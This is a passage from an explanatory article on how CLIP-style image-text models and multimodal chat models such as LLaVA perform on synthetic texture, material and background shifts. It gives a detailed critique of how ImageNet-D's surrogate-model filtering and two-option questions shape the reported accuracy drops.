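# How CLIP-style models and multimodal chat models fail when textures, materials and backgrounds are changed synthetically

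## CLIP-style models, multimodal chat models and their record on natural shifts

A CLIP-style model is a pair of neural networks that learn from captioned images. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers (a vector), a text encoder does the same for text, and training adjusts both until a picture and its caption get similar vectors. The name comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. People use these models to sort photographs into categories and search image collections. Developers also reuse the image encoder in multimodal chat models, which are language models that answer questions about pictures.

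CLIP is known largely for its robustness. Older image classifiers that did well on one collection of photographs usually did much worse on a second collection of the same kinds of object, while CLIP's accuracy fell far less. Since then, several research groups have used image generators or editors to change an object's texture, material or background while keeping it the same kind of object. Accuracy often drops a lot on these images. Which change does the most damage, and whether larger models or more varied training images fix the problem, both depend on how the models arrive at an answer and how researchers score it.

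### Contrastive pretraining

Training starts from pairs. OpenAI gathered 400 million images from the web, each with the text that accompanied it. At every step the training program draws a batch of $N$ pairs. The image encoder produces a vector $v_i$ for each image, the text encoder a vector $t_i$ for each caption, and the program scales all of them to length 1. The dot product $v_i \cdot t_j$ then measures how similar image $i$ is to caption $j$, on a scale from −1 to 1. Training lowers this quantity:

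$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{v_j\cdot t_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The first logarithm is higher when image $i$ lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The second is higher when caption $i$ lies closer to its own image than to the other images. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity count. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the web page that announced the model, describes the task as picking an image's true text out of 32,768 randomly sampled snippets. Comparing that many images with that many snippets would give over a billion similarities, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs.

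The training data doesn't mark which part of a picture the caption describes, so the model can lower its loss by using any feature that helps find the right caption. If most pictures with "camel" in the caption also contain sand, training can push the image encoder to represent sand in the same direction as camels. Such a link, which holds in the training data but does not define the class, is called a spurious correlation.

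### Zero-shot classification

A trained model of this kind can classify pictures into categories that nobody trained it to separate, which is why the procedure has the name zero-shot classification. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The text encoder turns each description into a vector, the image encoder does the same for the picture, and the class with the most similar vector wins. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) writes the resulting probability of class $y$, with vectors of length 1, as

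$$p_y = \frac{e^{v\cdot t_y/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{v\cdot t_j/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes on offer. Take three classes, a temperature of 0.01 and a photograph of a backpack. Then suppose an editor gives the backpack a knitted surface, and that this moves two of the similarities by 0.015 each. (The similarities are invented, and the probabilities follow from the formula.)

| Class description | Similarity, original | Probability, original | Similarity, edited | Probability, edited |
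|---|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a backpack | 0.270 | 88.0% | 0.255 | 26.9% |
| a photo of a cushion | 0.250 | 11.9% | 0.265 | 73.0% |
| a photo of a canoe | 0.200 | 0.1% | 0.200 | 0.1% |

A shift that is tiny on a scale from −1 to 1 can flip a fairly confident answer. The vector $v$ also represents the whole picture, so the formula cannot discount similarity that comes from the wool or the room behind the backpack. The probabilities always add up to 100% over the listed classes, even when none of the descriptions fits.

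OpenAI conceded that its zero-shot classifiers can also be sensitive to phrasing and sometimes need trial and error. Some researchers adapt the wording to the test. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), for example, uses "This is a sketch of a …" for a set of sketches and "This is an artistic rendering of …" for a set of artworks. This is reasonable, but it gives the model advance information about how the pictures differ from photographs. A user who asks for "a photo of a backpack" doesn't mention that the backpack is knitted.

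### How a chat model uses the image encoder

LLaVA is the usual example of a chat model with a CLIP encoder inside, partly because its parts are public and simple. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced it, joining CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder to the language model Vicuna. The encoder $g$ turns a picture $X_v$ into a grid of feature vectors, $Z_v = g(X_v)$, with one vector per small patch. A matrix $W$ then converts each vector to the size the language model uses for words, giving $H_v = W Z_v$. The language model receives these "visual tokens" along with the user's question and writes its reply one word-piece at a time.

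*Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) describes two training stages. In the first, the model learns from captioned web images, and only $W$ changes. In the second, it learns from conversations and instructions about pictures, and both $W$ and the language model change. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) counts about 150,000 of these conversations and instructions, all synthetic. Neither stage changes the image encoder. The next version, LLaVA-1.5, kept this plan but upgraded the parts. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) lists an encoder that takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels, a small two-layer network in place of the single matrix, and Vicuna 1.5. With patches 14 pixels wide, the encoder produces 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens per picture. LLaVA-NeXT, the version after that, also runs smaller pieces of the picture through the encoder separately, which gives the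 language model finer detail from the same kind of encoder.

The language model gets information about the picture only through the encoder. If the encoder gives a knitted backpack and a knitted cushion nearly the same features, the language model has little basis for telling them apart, however capable it is with text. This design is a reason to expect chat models to inherit the encoder's errors, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

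Chat models probably inherit only some of the CLIP encoder's weaknesses. Zero-shot classification reduces the image to one vector and compares it with a few fixed descriptions, whereas LLaVA passes the whole grid of image features to its language model. A wrong zero-shot answer therefore doesn't prove that the encoder lost the relevant detail. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared the two on ImageNet-D, a set of generated images with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, and LLaVA models did better than CLIP alone on some of the hard categories. Training the encoder further along with the language model would make the chat model's errors depend even less on the original CLIP's. The language model also brings associations learned from text, which could add errors that don't come from the encoder.

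### The natural-shift test sets

Nearly all the evidence for CLIP's robustness uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as its reference point. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50,000 images in 1,000 categories (*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, 2026). Researchers have built other test sets covering all or some of the same categories from pictures they found or photographed elsewhere. A move from ImageNet to one of these sets is a natural shift because the pictures differ but nobody synthesised or altered them for the test.

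ImageNet-V2 is the mildest shift. It was collected using the original ImageNet procedure, with small differences in how crowd workers selected the images. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, including embroidery, paintings and toys. ObjectNet has roughly 50,000 photographs that crowd workers took of everyday objects at odd angles, in odd positions and in front of varied backgrounds. Of its 313 classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet. ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes, chosen because an older classifier, a ResNet-50, got them wrong.

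In 2021 OpenAI set its best CLIP model against a ResNet-101, a conventional classifier that had learned from ImageNet's own labels and had exactly the same accuracy on ImageNet. These were the scores, in per cent:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
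| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

The most relevant rows are ObjectNet, which puts objects in front of unfamiliar backgrounds, and ImageNet-R, which includes animals made of thread and plastic. CLIP stayed accurate on both, while the older model's accuracy fell sharply. From this table alone, one would have expected CLIP to have little trouble with a knitted backpack or a backpack in an odd place.

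The ImageNet-A row exaggerates CLIP's advantage over the ResNet-101. The test set contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so the closely related ResNet-101 was bound to do badly, whereas CLIP was not. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted many classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ImageNet and found a sharp bend. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that point, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. A test set filtered this way is hard for the model used to filter it and for similar models, but it may not stay hard for long. The same applies to any synthetic test set whose makers discarded the images that some model got right.

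### Effective robustness

A model may score high on a shifted test set because it is a better classifier overall or because it loses less accuracy when the pictures change. Taori and colleagues give an example with two models. The first scores 80% on the reference set and 75% on the shifted set, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted pictures, but its accuracy drop (reference accuracy minus shifted accuracy) is 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

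Comparing drops alone isn't quite fair either, because drops vary with reference accuracy in a regular way. For 78 ordinary ImageNet classifiers, Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly. They fitted a curve $\beta$ through these ordinary models and defined the effective robustness of a model $f$ as its distance above the curve:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

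Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the reference set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. A model with $\rho = 0$ does exactly as well on the shifted pictures as its reference accuracy predicts. If we use the ResNet-101 in the table above as a rough stand-in for the curve at 76.2%, CLIP has an effective robustness of about 6 points on ImageNet-V2 and about 40 on ObjectNet.

Six points is a large gain compared with what earlier attempts had produced. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, 86 of which used a technique meant to make them robust, and most of the techniques did not improve robustness to natural shifts. Extra training data helped a little. One very large classifier trained with 300 million additional images dropped 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2, where the curve predicted a drop of 8.6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training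 (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) put the usual drop on that set at 12 points and CLIP's at 6, and traced the gain to the training images rather than to the captions or the loss.

Effective robustness also shows when an improvement is limited to the reference test set. When OpenAI fitted a new classifier to CLIP's image features using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven robustness test sets did not improve, so effective robustness fell.

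This record should probably have raised expectations for synthetic changes less than it seems to. Taori and colleagues also checked whether robustness to computer-made changes goes along with robustness on ImageNet-V2. The correlation was 0.24 for changes such as noise, blur and artificial weather, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks (tiny pixel changes computed to cause errors). Those alterations are cruder than a new background or material, and the classifiers were not CLIP-style models, so the result doesn't carry over directly. Still, it shows that robustness on one kind of test can be a poor guide to robustness on another. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, that CLIP's accuracy on a test picture rises with that picture's similarity to something in the training data. Sketches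 and embroidered animals are common on the web, and synthetic combinations such as knitted backpacks are presumably rarer.

A more recent and much wider comparison shows a weakness in CLIP models even on natural photographs. Tu and colleagues tested 84 zero-shot CLIP models and 127 conventional classifiers on ImageNet-X, a version of the ImageNet validation set with labels for naturally occurring factors such as pose, background and texture. For each factor, they measured effective robustness, which is whether a model does better on the photographs with that label than its overall accuracy predicts. CLIP models were ahead on six of ten factors, including texture, colour and shape, but behind on pose and partly visible objects. On background they followed the same trend as the other models, without the large advantage they had shown on ObjectNet. ObjectNet changes viewpoint and rotation along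 with the background, so a high score there doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) had found in *Spuriosity Rankings* that CLIP was the most dependent on spurious cues of 89 models. Despite CLIP's advantage on texture, every group of models in Tu and colleagues' data did worse on photographs with the texture label than on the whole set.

### Background, texture and material

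Each synthetic test is an attribute shift, meaning that it is meant to change one property at a time without changing the object's class. Three attributes recur in these tests. The background is the scene around the object, such as a kitchen, a beach or a plain white wall. Texture is the pattern on the object's surface, such as stripes, scales or a checkerboard. Material is the substance the object appears to be made of, such as wood, glass or wool.

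Background is the easiest to separate, since an outline around the object divides it from everything else. Texture and material overlap heavily. A knitted backpack has both a new material, wool, and a new texture, the regular loops of the stitches. No image generator can supply one without the other, because the loops are most of what makes wool look like wool. The same picture might therefore count as a texture change in one test and a material change in another. The backpack may also lose its crisp seams and sag a little, which changes its shape. Background isn't always separable either, since a glass backpack lets the scene behind it show through. When two studies reach different results on whether texture or material does more harm, part of the difference may come from how they label the changes, so it helps to check what the generator or editor did to the pictures.

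### Chance and the number of answer options

Accuracies from different tests are also hard to compare because the number of answer options varies. Random guessing among $K$ equally likely options is right $1/K$ of the time, which is 50% with two options, 25% with four, 0.5% with the 200 classes of ImageNet-A and 0.1% with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Chat models often get a handful of options, while CLIP-style models may have to choose among all 1,000 classes. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance with two options but far above chance with 1,000. Tu and colleagues avoided this problem when comparing CLIP with LLaVA by giving both the same four options.

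A simple correction for chance is $(\mathrm{acc} - 1/K)/(1 - 1/K)$, where $K$ is the number of options. It gives 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect score. An accuracy of 60% becomes 20% with two options, about 47% with four and almost exactly 60% with a thousand. The number of options also affects how to read a drop in accuracy. A model that falls from 70% to 50% is at chance if the test has two options, but keeps most of its above-chance accuracy if there are a thousand.

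Even for one model on one task, the score depends on the number of options. In an early test of celebrity recognition, OpenAI reported that CLIP was right 59.2% of the time with 100 candidates and 43.3% with 1,000. The score also depends on which options are listed, and the correction for chance can't account for that. In the backpack example, if "cushion" is removed from the list, the model labels the edited picture a backpack again, with a probability of 99.6%, because it gave "canoe" very little probability to begin with. A test maker who fills the list with the classes a model is most likely to confuse can push the model's accuracy below chance.

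## ImageNet-D: images generated from text and filtered for difficulty

ImageNet-D is a test set of 4,835 generated pictures of everyday objects with changed backgrounds, textures or materials, made from prompts such as "a knitted backpack". Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models on it and reported accuracy drops of up to 60 percentage points from ImageNet. The largest drop was for a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels. A CLIP model with the same architecture dropped 46 points, and the chat models dropped between 14 and 30. CLIP's drop comes mostly from how Zhang and colleagues chose the pictures, rather than from the changes to the objects or backgrounds.

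### Building the test set

They began with the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, such as benches, ladles and plungers. They then took lists of backgrounds, textures and materials from Broden, a collection of images labelled with visual concepts. Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model that generates pictures from text, received every pairing of a class with an item on the lists. (The prompt counts below come from multiplying the two.)

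| Attribute | Items on the list | Example prompt | Prompts | Images in the final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 468 | A backpack in the wheat field | 52,884 | 3,764 |
| Texture | 47 | A knitted backpack | 5,311 | 498 |
| Material | 32 | A backpack made of leather | 3,616 | 573 |

Each picture's label is the class named in its prompt. The generator produces a new backpack each time, so there is no photograph of the same backpack before the change. Changing only the texture in the prompt to "knitted" may also change the backpack's shape, the angle or the room, so the test controls the wording of the prompt more tightly than the picture. The texture and material lists also overlap, with "knitted" counted as a texture and "painted" as a material. Many of the pairings are ordinary, such as leather backpacks.

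Zhang and colleagues then filtered the pictures using four surrogate models, which help to decide which pictures go into a test set. Three were CLIP models: ViT-L/14 (ViT stands for vision transformer, a type of neural network), a version of it that takes larger pictures, and one built on a ResNet-50. The fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. They kept a picture only if all four models got it wrong. Among the pictures they kept, CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket, a bench in a swimming pool as swimming trunks, and a freckled spatula as a measuring cup.

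The supplement to *ImageNet-D* describes a later training experiment that used 111,098 generated images the surrogates had classified correctly. If those came from the same pool as the test images, the generator produced at least 116,000 images, and the final test set contains at most about 4% of them.

Image generators sometimes draw the wrong thing, so graduate students checked the labels, followed by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers were asked whether they could recognise the desired object, which the question named, and whether the object in the picture could be used as that object. A yes to either question was enough to confirm the label. Each batch of up to 20 pictures contained hidden checks: one picture that clearly showed the right object, one that showed a wrong object, and two that appeared twice. The researchers discarded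 the answers of anyone who failed a check. That left 679 workers, with 91.09% agreement on the pictures they sampled.

This is a decent check that the labels are defensible, but it doesn't measure how well people would do on the test. A worker who has just read the word "plunger" only needs to confirm it, whereas CLIP has to pick it from a long list. The second question also allows objects that few people would call by the label, as long as they could serve the same purpose. Neither question asks whether another object is in view, so the students presumably had to remove images where, for example, a badminton court in the background came with a racket.

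### Scores by attribute

The table shows the accuracies, in per cent, of the chat models and of the CLIP models that weren't surrogates. MiniGPT-4 and the first three LLaVA models use versions of the 13-billion-parameter language model Vicuna, and the last LLaVA model uses the 34-billion-parameter Hermes-Yi.

| Model | ImageNet | Background | Texture | Material | ImageNet-D, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
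| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.48 | 21.47 | 21.29 | 25.83 | 21.96 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.06 | 18.73 | 33.33 | 30.37 | 21.61 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 20.64 | 22.89 | 29.32 | 21.90 |
| LLaVA | 79.32 | 52.89 | 40.53 | 36.28 | 49.65 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.08 | 73.31 | 67.27 | 67.08 | 71.95 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 86.83 | 75.91 | 64.56 | 60.39 | 72.90 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 85.83 | 68.77 | 46.67 | 54.11 | 64.76 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 71.81 | 72.48 | 72.50 | 71.96 |

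Two of the three CLIP models score lowest on changed backgrounds. The third, the ResNet-101, scores 0.18 points lower on texture than on backgrounds, a difference of less than one picture out of 498. All four LLaVA models score highest on backgrounds and 6 to 22 points lower on their weakest attribute, which is material for three of them and texture for the 34B model. MiniGPT-4's three scores are within one point of each other.

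With about 500 texture and 570 material images, each of those scores has a margin of error of roughly four points either way, compared with one or two points for the 3,764 background images. The two-point gap between background and texture for CLIP ViT-B/16 could therefore easily be due to chance, but the 22-point gap for the largest LLaVA model is too large for that. Backgrounds also make up 78% of the images, so they have 78% of the weight in the overall score. If the three attributes counted equally, LLaVA's overall accuracy would be 43% instead of 49.65%.

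Zhang and colleagues remarked that LLaVA-NeXT has a lower overall score than LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet-D, although it does better on other benchmarks. This is true of the 34B version, the only LLaVA-NeXT model in the main paper, but the 13B version, reported in the supplement, scored a point higher than LLaVA-1.5. The 34B version's larger language model evidently didn't help here, although the two versions' language models, Hermes-Yi and Vicuna, differ in more than size.

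CLIP does well on ImageNet-D compared with older classifiers. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's labels had almost the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP ViT-B/16 (67.66% against 67.95%) but scored 12.64% on ImageNet-D, compared with CLIP's 21.9%. CLIP scored higher even though the images were chosen mainly because other CLIP models got them wrong.

### CLIP's accuracy before the filter

Zhang and colleagues also ran CLIP ViT-L/14 on all the generated images, before removing the easy ones. It scored 95.79% on backgrounds, 94.02% on textures and 93.75% on materials, compared with 74.64% on ImageNet and 66.91% on ObjectNet. The usual measure of the accuracy drop, ImageNet accuracy minus accuracy on the synthetic images, would therefore be about −20 points.

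They also point out that accuracy is lower on ImageNet-D than on ObjectNet, even though ObjectNet changes several properties of a picture at once and their prompts change only one. On the unfiltered pool, however, accuracy is almost 30 points higher than on ObjectNet. The filter produces the low scores, and without it CLIP's results would not be alarming.

Still, a score of 95% doesn't prove that the changes were harmless. Measuring their effect would require CLIP's score on plain pictures from the same generator, made from prompts such as "a photo of a backpack". If CLIP scored 99% on those, for example, then adding a background multiplied its errors by about four, and changing the material by about six, even though every score stayed above 93%.

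Backgrounds are the hardest category for CLIP in the filtered test set, but they were the least harmful of the three attributes in the unfiltered pool. CLIP's error rate there was 4.2% for backgrounds, 6.0% for textures and 6.3% for materials. For every 100 prompts, about 7 background pictures ended up in the test set, compared with 9 texture pictures and 16 material pictures. This also suggests that backgrounds were the least harmful, assuming that the generator drew equally many pictures per prompt and that the human check was equally strict with each kind.

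### How filtering turns 95% into 20%

An example with invented numbers shows how both results can be true. All four surrogates get the same 3,000 pictures wrong in a pool of 100,000, and those 3,000 become the test set. Model A is right on 95% of the pool, so it makes 5,000 errors, and 2,400 of them are in the test set because it resembles the surrogates. Model B is a weaker classifier that makes 10,000 errors, but only 1,500 of them are in the test set because it learned differently.

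| | Filtered part (3,000) | Everything else (97,000) | Whole pool (100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, errors | 2,400 | 2,600 | 5,000 |
| Model A, accuracy | 20.0% | 97.3% | 95.0% |
| Model B, errors | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |
| Model B, accuracy | 50.0% | 91.2% | 90.0% |

Model A makes half as many mistakes as model B and gets less than half its score on the test. In symbols, the accuracy on a filtered set is

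$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{filtered}} = 1 - P(\text{model wrong} \mid \text{all surrogates wrong})$$

If a model's errors had nothing to do with those of the surrogates, its accuracy on the test set would equal its accuracy on the whole pool, and model A would score 95% on both. A low score therefore indicates that a model shares the surrogates' mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often the model makes mistakes. The surrogates score zero whatever their quality. The large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, was a surrogate, so ImageNet-D can't be used to check whether a larger CLIP model does better than a smaller one.

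This probably explains why backgrounds go from CLIP's easiest category to its hardest. A badminton court suggests a particular wrong answer, and CLIP models that learned from the same captions will tend to make the same mistake. A freckled spatula doesn't suggest such an obvious wrong answer. So material changes could cause errors more often, while background changes cause errors that more CLIP models share. This is a guess about models other than ViT-L/14, the only one with a reported score on the pool.

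Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that backgrounds act in this way. They used CLIP to find the ImageNet photographs most similar to pictures from ImageNet-D. In the examples they show, the retrieved photographs had a similar background, or contained an object that usually goes with such a background, rather than the object in the query. The search compares images only with images, so the wording of the class descriptions can't be responsible. But they don't report how often this happens, and their examples come from a set of known failures.

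Filtering for difficulty also selects images that the generator got wrong. If Stable Diffusion made mistakes in 2% of the images in our invented pool, and CLIP, with 95% accuracy, misclassified all of them, they would make up 40% of its errors. People removed the obvious mistakes from ImageNet-D, but borderline images would still be far more common in the final set than in the pool.

### Ordinary photographs through the same filter

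Zhang and colleagues checked the headline result more directly by applying the same filtering to ImageNet. They kept the photographs that the surrogate models got wrong and tested three other models on them.

| Model | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, filtered | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 11.09 | 21.90 |
| LLaVA | 79.32 | 41.43 | 49.65 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 65.22 | 71.96 |

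All three did worse on the filtered photographs than on the generated pictures. CLIP's accuracy falls by 57 points on the photographs, which have no synthetic changes, and by 46 points on ImageNet-D. The 46-point drop therefore isn't evidence of a special weakness to changes in texture, material or background.

The photographs may not really be harder, though, because many ImageNet labels are wrong. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 31,250 validation images from 625 ImageNet classes. For nearly 14% of them, annotators did not include the original label among the correct ones. When a good model classifies a mislabelled photograph correctly, it is marked wrong. The same happens to the surrogates, so the filter keeps the photograph. If one photograph in seven is mislabelled and CLIP ViT-L/14 misses about one in four, mislabelled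 photographs could make up a large share of the filtered set. ImageNet-D should have fewer mislabelled images because its labels were checked after filtering. The comparison shows that filtering alone is enough to produce scores this low, but it can't show which kind of picture is harder.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the same numbers more favourably. In their view, an ideal hard test would contain images that every model fails on. Since they can't test future models, they look for images that several known models, called surrogates, all fail on, and then check whether new models fail on them too. They tried between one and eight surrogates and found that the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 fell as they added more, though it fell more slowly after four. They take the results on filtered ImageNet photographs as confirmation that generated images expose shared failures about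 as well as real ones do, at a lower cost.

An older argument for filtering comes from *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), which describes typical ImageNet photographs as simple, clear close-ups. These may be too easy to represent the images a model is given elsewhere. Removing the easy pictures also removes those that a model gets right through a spurious cue, such as grass behind a cow. This argument seems right to methodologists who want hard cases for debugging, and ImageNet-D is useful for that. But it is misleading to subtract a score on images picked because models fail on them from a score on ordinary photographs and call the difference a loss of robustness.

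### Why CLIP finds the pool easy

CLIP does 20 points better on generated images of freckled and knitted objects than on photographs, which is a little odd. The image generator may be one reason. Stable Diffusion 2.1 turns its prompts into vectors with a text encoder from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP, and generates an image to match those vectors. CLIP then matches the image to a class name. If both text encoders relate words to visual features in similar ways, the generator would tend to draw the features that CLIP associates with the class name. The encoders aren't identical, however, because OpenCLIP's models have their own weights and training data.

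A result in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) fits this suspicion. The paper compares generated pictures with real ones retrieved from a web collection, after filtering both by CLIP similarity to the class. On average, the generated pictures' CLIP scores were as high as those of the real ones or higher, even though the generated pictures were less useful for training.

An equally plausible, more mundane explanation is that generated pictures tend to show one large object that is typical of its class. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) reports that prompting a generator with bare ImageNet class names produced a very uniform set, so real ImageNet images were used to vary it. A generated picture of a backpack, even one in a wheat field, has few of the problems found in photographs, such as clutter, partly hidden objects and wrong labels.

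Testing an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which has no text encoder, could separate the two explanations. If it also does much better on the pool than on photographs, the pictures are easy, but if only CLIP-style models do, the shared ancestry matters. Zhang and colleagues report pool accuracy only for CLIP ViT-L/14, so the question is open. If the generator's images are especially easy for CLIP, the 95% figure would overstate CLIP's real tolerance of odd materials.

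### The two-option question

Zhang and colleagues tested the chat models differently from the CLIP models. A chat model's free-text answer might not contain any class name on the list, so they asked for the main object in the image and told the model to choose between the correct class and the wrong class to which CLIP ViT-L/14 gave the highest confidence.

For an ImageNet-D picture, the wrong option given to the chat models is always the class CLIP ViT-L/14 chose, because the set includes only pictures that this model misclassified. For an ordinary ImageNet photograph, the wrong option is usually CLIP's second choice, since CLIP classifies about three in four of those correctly. The chat models therefore face a harder pair of options on ImageNet-D than on ImageNet, and part of their drop in accuracy comes from the options rather than the pictures.

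Chance is 50% here, so LLaVA's overall score of 49.65% is no better than guessing. Its scores of 40.53% on texture and 36.28% on material are clearly below chance, and 500 pictures are enough to rule out bad luck. LLaVA must prefer the same wrong answer as CLIP, at least for these pictures. With the correction for chance from the previous section, MiniGPT-4's drop from ImageNet grows from 17 to 34 points and LLaVA's from 30 to 59. The drop for CLIP ViT-B/16, which had many more options, stays at about 46. The chat models' losses therefore looked smaller largely because they had only two options, and LLaVA's corrected loss is larger than CLIP's.

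The order of the options could also affect scores. In the template that Zhang and colleagues print, the correct class comes first. If they never changed the order, a model that tends to pick the first option would score too high, and one that tends to pick the last would score too low. That alone wouldn't explain why LLaVA does better on backgrounds than on materials, since the order is the same for both.

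The choice of wrong option might affect how well chat models do on texture and material pictures. For the plunger on the badminton court, the wrong option was "tennis racket", which a chat model can reject by noticing that there is no racket. For the spatula, it was "measuring cup", another kitchen utensil with a handle. If many texture and material pictures have a wrong option that looks like the object, chat models would do worse on them for a reason that has little to do with texture or material. CLIP models don't choose between these options, so the reversal between CLIP and LLaVA may partly come from the difference between the two tests. Tu and colleagues' comparison, which gives both the same options, is better evidence that the models themselves differ.

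More recent work confirms how much these choices matter. Kisel and colleagues gave newer chat models four options for ImageNet photographs and found accuracy 10 to 15% lower when the wrong options were classes that another classifier tends to confuse with the right one than when they were random classes. Even so, the models did better with four options than on harder versions of the task. *DatBench* (2026) reports drops of up to 35% when multiple-choice questions about images were made open-ended. An accuracy of 72% on ImageNet-D is therefore weak evidence of how often MiniGPT-4 would answer "plunger" without being given options. The multiple-choice workaround is also becoming unnecessary, since Kisel and colleagues could put all 1,000 ImageNet classes into the prompt for most of their models and match any answer outside the list to the nearest class name.

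### Chat models that contain a surrogate

The LLaVA models have another disadvantage, because their image encoders come from the surrogate models used for filtering. The original LLaVA uses CLIP ViT-L/14, and later versions use its higher-resolution variant. ImageNet-D includes only images that both of these models misclassified in zero-shot classification. MiniGPT-4 uses a different CLIP-style encoder, EVA-CLIP, which was not used in the filtering.

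This might explain the pattern across attributes. All four models that contain a surrogate are weaker on texture and material, while MiniGPT-4, which doesn't contain one, is not. But MiniGPT-4 is a single exception, and it also differs from LLaVA in its training and in how it connects the encoder to the language model.

The explanation doesn't account for the overall scores. LLaVA-1.5 has a surrogate encoder and scores 71.95%, almost the same as MiniGPT-4's 71.96%. It also beats the original LLaVA by 22 points, although both have surrogate encoders. The two LLaVA-NeXT models, which start from the same encoder, are 18 points apart on texture. Something beyond the encoder's zero-shot mistakes must produce these gaps, and the obvious candidates are the language model and its training on visual questions.

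LLaVA-1.5 picks the right class for 72% of pictures that its own encoder, used as a zero-shot classifier, all got wrong. Some of those correct answers are guesses, but many of the others presumably rely on detail in the grid of image features that zero-shot classification doesn't use.

### Augmentation, architecture and pretraining

Zhang and colleagues then tested what might improve the scores, using ordinary classifiers instead of CLIP-style models. They started with data augmentation, which alters the training pictures so that a model learns to cope with variety. All the models were ResNet-50s, and the four augmentation methods were already known to help on ImageNet-C, a test set of photographs with noise, blur and similar damage. The ImageNet-C column gives mean corruption error, so lower is better.

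| Training method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-D accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.82 | 81.74 | 10.22 |
| SIN (repainted textures) | 63.42 | 78.45 | 8.81 |
| AugMix (mixed distortions) | 66.88 | 74.70 | 8.75 |
| ANT (learned noise) | 65.95 | 76.74 | 10.09 |
| DeepAugment (distortions made by altering a network) | 66.54 | 70.31 | 9.37 |

Every method reduced the error on ImageNet-C, but none raised accuracy on ImageNet-D, not even SIN, which trains on pictures with swapped textures. This agrees with what Taori and colleagues found for natural shifts, where models trained on pictures with blur or altered brightness gained little effective robustness. But this test could easily miss an improvement. One of the four surrogates was a ResNet-50, so Zhang and colleagues had selected pictures that this kind of model gets wrong, and differences are hard to see when accuracies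 are near 10%. (The baseline is presumably a separately trained copy, since the surrogate itself would score zero.) The test also leaves out the easier 96% of the pool, so it wouldn't show an improvement there.

Moving from a vision transformer to two newer designs, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, improved accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNet-D's backgrounds but slightly reduced it on texture and material. More training data helped on all three ImageNet-D attributes. A ConvNeXt first trained on ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection with about 22,000 classes, was more accurate than one trained only on the usual 1,000 classes, with the largest gain on backgrounds.

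This mildly supports the idea that more varied data helps. But it rests on one pair of models, and ImageNet-22K adds both more pictures and more kinds of object, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. The models were also supervised classifiers, and CLIP's training data was already far larger and messier than ImageNet-22K.

### Training on generated pictures

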